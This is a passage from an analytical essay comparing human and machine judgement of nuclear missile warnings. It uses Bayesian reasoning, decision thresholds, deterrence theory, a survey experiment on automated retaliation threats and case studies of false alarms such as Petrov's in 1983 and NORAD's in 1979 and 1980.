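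So the broad claim that people judge intentions and choose responses better than machines is not established, though some narrower claims about a particular officer and a particular program might be established. Armed forces could use recorded launches to compare how well people and machines detect and track missiles, and they may already have done so in secret.

### Steady mistakes and success in games

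Applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is good. Suppose an officer misreads one ambiguous signal in five, and three officers must agree before a warning goes further. If their mistakes were independent, all three would misread the same signal once in 125 times. Three copies of a program that always misreads the same fifth of signals would all be wrong one time in five. Real officers share screens and training, so they make some of the same mistakes, and programs of different design would do better than copies. But replacing varied people with one consistent program can remove a safeguard even if the program makes no more mistakes than each person does. Language models may not even be consistent, as the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues found.

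Success in games is also weak evidence that machines would judge nuclear risk well. Lowther and McGiffin themselves pointed out that the champion Go program learned by playing over and over, which nobody can do with nuclear war. O'Brien added that a Go player can always see every stone, whereas an enemy would feed sensors false data before a war and attack them during it. Statistical formulas often predict as well as experts or better, but in fields with many similar cases whose results are known. Geist and Lohn worried that everyday successes such as route planning would give people unjustified confidence in machines for nuclear decisions. But people have no nuclear war to learn from either, so the lack of experience weakens the case for machines without adding much to the case for people.

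Test scores are even less informative when there is an adversary, because a program's error rate on ordinary launches is a poor guide to its error rate on signals an enemy has chosen to fool it. Geist and Lohn warn that an enemy may be able to fool the program without having access to it. They also imagine an attacker that might strike because it believes, even mistakenly, that it has found a pattern of launches the AI will classify as harmless. For this reason, AI Frontiers says an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to be extremely hard to manipulate as well as more capable than people.

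Whichever side should have to prove its case, a lack of proof for one is not proof for the other. O'Brien writes that a computer working with corrupted data "could quite possibly do far worse" than humans, just after saying that nobody knows how well humans would do. It is also a mistake to conclude from a list of human blunders that a machine would have avoided them. Andrews was more careful, giving the example of an automated reminder to check where the nuclear weapons were before take-off, which would have been useful in 2007 and doesn't require a machine with good judgement.

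### Where the two views conflict

Someone who believes machines are already better at a task can't also say that nobody knows who is better at it. If tests showed that software tracked missiles with fewer errors than operators did, the argument from missing evidence would no longer apply to tracking. It would still apply to advice on escalation, where it also weakens the claim that machines are better. Geist and Lohn expected an AI adviser to be dangerous at first and more reliable than people later. It is hard to see how a government would know when the dangerous period had ended, because there are no correct answers to score the advice against.

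Keay tries to avoid this difficulty by calling prediction "the wrong benchmark". He thinks the models are useful because they show many ways a crisis could go. But a model that left out the most likely route to war could mislead a leader badly, and the leader would have no obvious way of noticing beforehand.

The two views also lead to different policies. Mineiro would bring more AI into warning and analysis now. Someone who thinks only that the evidence is missing would want to give officers and software the same tests first, and could keep the present arrangements in the meantime. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin describe is the hardest to defend on either view, because it would need software that can recognise a real nuclear attack with nobody checking, and no one has had a real attack to test such software on.

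## What would make one decision-maker better than another

Judging a missile warning takes two separate abilities, telling real attacks from false alarms and setting a sensible decision threshold. The threshold is the probability of a real attack above which the decision-maker would act. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, says a threshold converts evidence "that is a matter of degree" into a yes or a no.

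Suppose officer A reports 99% of real attacks but mistakes 10% of harmless events for attacks, while officer B reports 90% of real attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless events. Which officer looks better depends on whether we count missed attacks or false alarms. Psychologists usually model this sort of task with two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for the strength of the evidence in real attacks and one for its strength in harmless events. On that model, A and B are equally good at telling the two apart, but A acts on weaker evidence. A program that caught 99% of attacks and mistook only 1% of harmless events would be better than both officers, because neither could match it by requiring more or less evidence before reporting an attack.

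Better software still needs a threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, studied algorithms that decide which airline passengers get extra screening. However accurate the algorithm, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones, so someone has to choose the threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, point to similar problems in medicine, manufacturing and the military.

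Every nuclear warning so far has been false, so we can't tell from the record whether an officer who dismissed one was good at recognising false alarms or just needed a lot of convincing to believe any warning.

### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a chance of 1 in 4 becomes odds of 1 to 3:

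odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack before the alarm come from the base rate, which is how often events of this kind turn out to be real attacks. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there isn't.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the events a warning system examines is a real attack (an invented number, and surely too high). A sensor gives an alarm in 99% of real attacks and in 1% of harmless events, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99. It raises the odds of a real attack from 1:9,999 to 99:9,999, or 1:101. The probability of a real attack is still just under 1%.

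About 1% of the sensor's alarms would be real. This surprises many people, who expect something like 99%. A million events would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also give false alarms for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events, or about 101 false alarms for every true one.

If a second sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 99, to 99 to 101, which is a chance of about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise the chance to 99%. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls back to 1 in 10,000, because the absence of an alarm from a good sensor is also strong evidence.

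All this depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If both sensors send their data through one computer and the fault is in the computer, the second alarm will follow the first whether or not there is an attack. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the chance of an attack stays near 1%. Even if only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, two alarms raise the chance of an attack to only about 8%.

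According to Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers*, American and Russian warning systems look for events that satellites and radars detect at the same time. This screens out errors that affect only one kind of sensor, but not faults elsewhere in the system, such as the bad computer chip that caused an American alarm in 1980. It also doesn't help when both kinds of sensor correctly detect a real missile that isn't part of a nuclear attack.

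An officer who reviews the software's output adds much more when they have separate evidence, such as information from a telephone call to a radar site, than when they have only the output.

The base rate matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, the base rate might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, so a single alarm would bring the chance of an attack to 50%. The American system once worked roughly like this. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack, so one false alarm during a tense period could have led to such a report. In a crisis, NORAD was even prepared to count the unexplained loss of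 a sensor as a sign of attack.

Taking tension into account is right, and a machine that ignored it would be a worse judge. But in the invented example, tension deserves the same weight as a sensor only if it makes an attack 99 times more likely, and nobody has the data to say whether it does.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a leader has to choose between launching and waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the extra loss from launching when the alarm is false, and *M* the extra loss from failing to answer a real attack. The expected loss from launching is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *M*. Launching has the smaller expected loss only when

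*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In the example above, it would take three independent alarms to pass that threshold.

Another leader might think a mistaken launch is a hundred times as bad as failing to answer a real attack. This leader would launch only if the probability of an attack were above 100/101, or 99.01%. Three alarms give a probability of 98.98%, so this leader would wait where the other would launch. The two agree about every probability, so no test of accuracy could show which of them is right.

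Part of that disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks retaliation would save nobody once the missiles are in the air will put *M* close to zero, and so the threshold close to 100%. Someone who counts only deaths in their own country will give a different ratio from someone who counts all deaths. Unal and colleagues say that the question of which nuclear risks are acceptable has no definitive answer and rests partly on political judgement.

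Military facts also affect the ratio. A country whose submarines would survive an attack loses much less by waiting than one with all its missiles in silos. A government can therefore raise its threshold by making its forces harder to destroy, even if nobody's judgement improves.

Software could apply the rule exactly. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a test for attack decisions that combines the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but someone would still have to supply the losses. The designers of rule-based software at least have to write down its threshold. A language model that recommends launching or waiting also has an implicit threshold, but probably nobody chose it.

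Human thresholds are often vague as well. War on the Rocks describes the American option to launch under attack as applying when sensor data gives "medium or high confidence" of a threat. If medium confidence meant 50%, launching would make sense only if the President thought a mistaken launch was no worse than an unanswered attack. The phrase describes when the option becomes available, and the President must still decide whether to use it. Barrett explains that launching on warning differs from launching under attack mainly in requiring less evidence, which raises the potential for false indications.

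A sensible threshold also depends on the action. Putting commanders on alert needlessly does far less harm than launching needlessly. If missing an attack is a thousand times as bad as a needless alert, an analyst should raise the alert whenever the chance of attack is above about 0.1%, and a single alarm in the example is more than enough to justify that. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this kind of decision. The analyst uses each new signal to update the probabilities, estimates how the crisis will develop, and compares raising the alert now with waiting for more information. Waiting may prevent a false alert, but it leaves less time to respond.

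One test case for the model was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were bad enough that the method might have given leaders useful warning. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was also informative, but Americans misread it at the time. The model assumes that the analyst and the leader agree about how bad each outcome would be. Without that agreement, an analyst who was ideal for one President could be too nervous or too relaxed for the next.

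### When nobody knows the probabilities

The base rate in the example was invented because no real one exists. *What Are the Odds* (2013) calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for estimates from so little data and uses Bayesian reasoning instead. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* also treats a probability as a degree of belief, but warns that the figures "may be fuzzy" when little evidence supports them. An imprecise base rate can greatly change the result. If the base rate in the example were 1 in a million, two independent alarms would give a chance of about 1% instead of 50%.

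The economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as they do for dice or for house fires in a large city, while under uncertainty they have no reliable way to work them out. Detecting a launch has some features of risk, but judging an opponent's intentions is much closer to uncertainty.

A strict Bayesian would reply that anyone can form a degree of belief about anything and should treat it like any other probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command and control as an analyst at RAND, described an experiment that makes this harder to accept. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when offered "red or yellow" against "black or yellow", most prefer "black or yellow".

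No estimate of the number of black balls justifies both preferences. Preferring red to black makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if there are more than 30. People seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know. A program that always used a single estimate for each unknown chance would never be inconsistent in this way. Theorists disagree about whether that would make it a better decision-maker, since some see the human pattern as a mistake and others see it as reasonable caution.

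Other decision rules don't use probabilities. The table gives invented losses for a leader who has received an alarm, where 100 is the worst.

| | Attack is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launch | 92 | 80 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of launching is 92 and the worst result of waiting is 100, so a decision-maker following the rule would launch.

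The minimax-regret rule looks at how much worse each choice is than the best choice would have been. Waiting during a real attack costs 8 more than launching would have, and launching on a false alarm costs 80 more than waiting would have. The rule keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can, so it recommends waiting. (These losses have the same ten-to-one ratio as before, so a leader who trusted a probability would launch above 91%.)

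Both rules lead to bad decisions if followed mechanically. Someone using maximin would launch even if the chance of a real attack were one in a million, but would change that decision if the loss from a mistaken launch were 101 instead of 80. Someone using minimax regret would wait even if the chance of a real attack were 99.9%. A good sensor seems worth using even if its reading doesn't give an exact probability. It is probably more sensible to work with a range of probabilities and see whether the choice changes within it. If it does, cautious people can still disagree about which mistake to guard against.

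The table also works only if someone has listed every possibility. Unal and colleagues point out that complex systems contain "unknown unknowns", incidents that nobody could identify beforehand. For example, an accidental launch by the other side fits neither column very well.

### Good outcomes and good decisions

Suppose a leader whose threshold for launching is 91% receives a warning that is 95% likely to be real, and waits. One time in 20 the alarm will be false, and people will praise the leader's judgement even though the decision was poor by the leader's own values. Launching could likewise have been a defensible decision with a terrible result.

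People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. Their subjects rated it higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both cases.

A short run of good outcomes is weak evidence of good judgment. Suppose one leader would launch by mistake in 1 of every 100 false alarms and another in 1 of every 1,000. After ten false alarms, the more dangerous leader would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the safer one about 99%.

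Barrett and colleagues faced this problem when they modelled how likely leaders are to launch after a serious but mistaken warning. For quiet periods they found one usable case, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. They first treated every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of 50%. One case without a launch lowers the average to a third. For crises they had no cases, so the average stayed at 50%. These averages mostly reflect the starting assumption, which a single good outcome can't change much, so they shouldn't be taken as a measure of how reckless leaders are.

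It is fairer to judge a decision by what the person or machine knew at the time and by whether the same method would do well over many varied cases.

### When it helps to be unable to stop

Besides affecting the response to an alarm, the choice of decision-maker can affect deterrence, because an opponent decides whether to attack partly by predicting how the other side would respond.

The leader who would choose best after an attack isn't necessarily the one who is best at preventing it. Suppose one country can attack and the other can then choose whether to retaliate. Retaliation can't undo the attack and may bring on further destruction, so a humane and sensible leader might hold back. But if the attacker expects that, the threat of retaliation won't deter it. A country that had somehow made retaliation automatic might deter an attack and so never have to retaliate. The American economist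 Thomas Schelling worked out much of this logic in the 1960s.

Schelling's solution was a threat that "leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, repeat his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, making an accident more likely, and the other may give in. Another common example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

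Leaders can do something similar without machines, for example by letting junior officers launch or by putting forces on high alert. But someone still has to choose to launch, and an opponent may doubt that anyone would. An automatic system removes most of that doubt. The Soviet Perimeter system was only partly automatic. It monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a bunker. The system required much stronger evidence than a radar track, but Barrett still treats a false indication from it as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

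The trouble with a commitment to retaliate is that it also applies when the alarm is false. Invented yearly risks show how the two effects can work against each other:

| | Deliberate attack | Accidental launch | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People decide | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Automated retaliation | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

Automation halves the risk of a deliberate attack but raises the total risk. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 36% with automation and 28% without it. With these numbers, automation would reduce the total risk only if it kept the risk of an accidental launch below 0.6% a year.

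The machine would be safer under other assumptions. If the yearly risk of deliberate attack were 5% and automation halved it, the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 3.5% despite the extra accidents. The argument therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. It also leaves a lot out. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, uses 14 scenarios to cover the ways a nuclear war could start, and several could change if one side automated. For example, the opponent might automate too, or attack the warning system.

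### Testing whether automated threats are more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of Schelling's argument in three survey experiments in Britain. They circulated the results in 2025 and published them in a journal article, *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

The experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI systems will launch a nuclear attack automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the systems are on.

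The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, who were told outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, dropped that sentence because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few, each MP read both versions, in random order.

The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control.

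| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the non-automated one. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin. Automation didn't make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general, or more willing to spend money on defence.

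Making the threat explicit also had a large effect, with or without a machine. The same 800 people had first read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and 35% of them thought Russia would probably use one if NATO defied it. After an explicit threat, 56% did. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%, so a leader could gain some leverage just by stating a nuclear threat clearly.

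The result for MPs is the hardest to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. That would fit both Ellsberg's finding and the maximin rule. MPs may also have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It included only 117 MPs and found an effect on one of the three measures, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

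Participants in all three experiments said in peacetime what they would support, and were told that the automatic system was definitely on. A real opponent would have to guess whether it was on. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a leader could make the claim more believable with a demonstration or public statements, and that even some uncertainty might be frightening enough. But a leader would have a strong reason to announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it, and an opponent would know that.

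The experiments also don't show whether a machine would judge a warning correctly. A machine is more effective as a threat because it would act regardless of the consequences, and that would be true even if it were bad at telling a real attack from a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason for a state to build such a system.

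## False alarms and what they show about human judgement

On several occasions, warning systems have reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, and the people on duty had minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings. Outside these false alarms, officers have judged nuclear warnings only in exercises. The most famous false alarm is the Soviet one of 1983.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

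Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

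Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what probably happened. The satellite was 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up. High clouds above the base then reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software mistook the glare for a rocket's plume. As more clouds caught the light, more false launches appeared. If this is right, the alarm came from an input the designers hadn't foreseen rather than from a broken part.

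Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He understood that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense. He didn't trust the new satellites, and he thought the alarm had passed through the automatic checks too quickly. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing.

The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence that the alarm was false. The radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. A missile from Montana takes around 30 minutes to arrive, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack either. The number of missiles was better evidence, if Petrov was right about American plans. In a 2013 interview he said he had never been sure that the alarm was false.

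Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he later said that he had defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", and in other accounts he waited for confirmation. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, has since argued that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov told his superiors he judged it false.

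Podvig's version seems the most likely. Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for more information, which suggests that they already knew of the alarm. The general who first made the incident public said he had received Petrov's report. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log, but if he had disobeyed orders, they would probably have reprimanded him for that instead. His centre existed to check the satellites' warnings, so calling one false was part of his job. But he also said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have followed their instructions and reported a launch. He may therefore have departed from normal practice without disobeying orders.

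Experts disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, who studied Cold War command systems, believed that Soviet leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated. Podvig says that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and that the Soviet Union would have launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At most, he says, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single system's data, but any government would want to give that assurance.

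Podvig's account is more convincing because it describes the procedure, whereas Blair's relies more on the mood in Moscow. The radars would also have shown after about 15 minutes that the satellite warning was false. A mistake by Petrov would probably have made that time very dangerous without causing a war. But frightened leaders don't always follow procedure, so nobody can rule out that war would have followed.

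### Test data on a live screen

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the apparent attack had all the signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have wrongly suggested that this attack was real.

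The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers, and the data had somehow crossed into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. People had connected a test computer to the live system, which then automatically sent the simulated attack data to command centres in three countries.

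Duty officers caught the error by comparing the display with the sensor data. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told President Jimmy Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancies within 60 seconds. They and their colleagues on a conference call rejected the alarm in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, but the President was not aboard.

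The false data from the training tape reached NORAD's display but not the sensors' own lines to the other command posts. The officers compared one set of sensor data with another and needed no outside information, and software could do that too. This changes the earlier argument that an AI using only the combined sensor data would have classified the false data as an attack. It would have done so if its designers had connected it only to NORAD's output.

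In those few minutes the alarm still reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He took a call at three in the morning and heard that about 250 missiles were coming. He said he would wait for confirmation before waking the President. In a second call he heard that the number was 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, so the details may not be exact. If it is roughly right, Brzezinski followed good procedure by asking for confirmation, but the second call made the attack look bigger.

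### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's backup centre showed 9,000. The only response was to start a technical investigation. On 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, within about two minutes of the first signal.

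In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The posts had good reason to, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that one screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

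Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. A later reconstruction from declassified documents, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), gives a much less favourable account. The incident lasted 33 minutes. NORAD reported that all was clear about three minutes after the first signal and called the information false after about 15. But at 24 minutes, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people and sets off preparations for an attack. As a result, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

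Hart and Goldwater say that the officer called this conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the reconstruction, that explanation is far too generous, since he could have ended the incident much earlier. In either case, the officers recognised a false alarm but kept carrying out steps meant for a real one.

The false alarm happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in their earlier configuration to reproduce the fault. A software change that should have caught the error didn't, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

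Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is several decisions away from sending it to attack. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape.

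### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. The radar was working properly, but the crew didn't know about the launch because the notice Norway had sent Russia weeks earlier never reached them.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that the danger was as great as this suggests. Accounts differ slightly on timing but agree that Russian officers tracked the rocket for some minutes and saw that it was heading away from Russia.

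According to many accounts, Russian planners feared that a single missile would explode high above the country to blind its radars before the main attack. An officer following Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a few missiles would have dismissed this attack too. The rule gave the right answer in 1983 and 1995, but an enemy who knew that officers used it would have had a good reason to begin with one missile.

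### Would a written rule have done as well?

A rule could have barred anyone from treating an alarm as an attack until a second kind of sensor confirmed it over a separate line. Applying it would have taken little judgement. Hart and Goldwater call the American use of both satellites and radars a "fundamental and critical design feature" of many years' standing, so the case for such a rule doesn't rest only on hindsight.

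Two less famous alarms help test it. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea off Oregon. The radar was tracking an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four real launches, and one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

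| Alarm | What set it off | Would the rule have rejected it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | A falling rocket body on one radar | Probably, as satellites should have seen no launch |
| November 1979 | Simulated data | Yes, if it used the sensors' own data |
| March 1980 | Four real missiles in an exercise | No |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip | Yes |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Yes, after about 15 minutes |
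| January 1995 | A real research rocket | Not reliably |

The rule would probably have rejected five of the seven alarms. The other two involved real rockets, which a second sensor might well have confirmed. Judging those two correctly depended on knowing where the rocket was going, which computers are good at working out once they have tracked it for long enough. A rule that also required a track towards the country's own territory would have helped in 1995, but it might not have helped in March 1980, when the early estimate of the track included American territory.

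In June 1980 part of the trouble was a written rule that told SAC's duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, whatever the sensors showed. After the two alarms, the Air Force told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's message with the data directly from the sensors. This is very close to the confirmation rule. The Air Force evidently didn't want to rely on its officers' good sense to make the comparison every time.

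However, the events of 3 October 1979 count in favour of discretion. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a conference that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The staff considered calling one, but Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences shows nothing above a threat assessment for that day. The staff seem to have rightly held back when procedure required them to escalate.

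The rule can also leave little time to respond. In 1983 it would have meant waiting until any missiles came within radar range, about 15 minutes before impact. If the attack came from a nearby submarine, or if an enemy had first destroyed one kind of sensor, confirmation might come too late or not at all. This matters less to a government that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union did.

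Most of these alarms show that people did better than the particular equipment they had, not that the task needed a human being. In 1983, Petrov correctly judged that the Soviet software had raised a false alarm, which was a real success. But the following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from another angle, so that the two satellites could not both be dazzled at once. With that second view, software could probably have rejected the same alarm.

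### Calm politics and luck

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents, doubts that the good outcomes prove the safeguards were good. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a serious crisis. Officers might then have been more nervous and sent the bombers into the air.

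A false alarm could plausibly coincide with a real missile test. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 took place less than three months before the faulty chip reported submarine-launched missiles. If both had happened in the same few minutes, the satellites would have detected real launches from submarines, and the officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the warning, which was that the sensors had detected nothing. The conflicting displays, with four missiles on one screen and 200 on another, should still have made them suspicious, but the warning would have been much harder to judge.

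The political context made some false alarms easier to dismiss than others. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good in 1995, so a surprise attack seemed unlikely. They were bad in 1980 and worse in 1983, but neither alarm came during a direct confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis. No large, convincing false alarm is publicly known to have occurred at the height of such a crisis.

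Officers also had a lot of practice dismissing alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences, nearly two a week, between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. At most four led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the highest-level conference, which brings in the President. Someone who has seen a hundred harmless alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. In June 1980 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one.

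Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that people have become overconfident about controlling nuclear weapons because they don't take luck seriously. By luck he means that a good outcome didn't depend on the safeguards, or came about even though they had failed. Petrov's own account fits this definition. If he was right that his colleagues would have reported a launch, the correct judgement depended on who was on duty that night. By his account, most of the people who might have been in the bunker would have got it wrong, which undercuts the usual moral that what mattered was having a human there. He may have been unfair to his colleagues, though, and nobody tested them.

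Some of the successes were due to good design. The command posts had direct lines from the sensors so that officers could check one source against another, and in 1979 and 1980 they did. But it was luck that the test data and the faulty chip affected only one of the routes.

### Five alarms and no launch

No one launched a weapon by mistake during the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980, September 1983 or January 1995. How much does that tell us about the chance of a mistaken launch in the next serious alarm?

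Let *f* be the chance that a serious false alarm leads to a mistaken launch. If *f* is the same every time and the alarms are independent, the chance of five alarms with no launch is (1 − *f*)⁵. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five serious alarms without a launch are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45% per alarm. That figure is an upper limit, and a rate of one in a thousand would fit the record even better. But five good outcomes are too few to rule out a dangerously high rate. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 serious alarms without a launch.

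The assumption of independence is doubtful. The two alarms in June 1980 came from the same chip, three days apart, and by the second one the officers had been through it all before. People also changed the equipment and procedures after most of the alarms. And the five alarms come from two countries with different systems, so a single failure rate for all of them is a fiction. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a serious alarm:

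| Alarms counted | Number | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| American alarms among the five | 3 | 63% |
| The five, with June 1980 counted once | 4 | 53% |
| All five | 5 | 45% |
| Also October 1979 and March 1980 | 7 | 35% |
| All conferences on possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |

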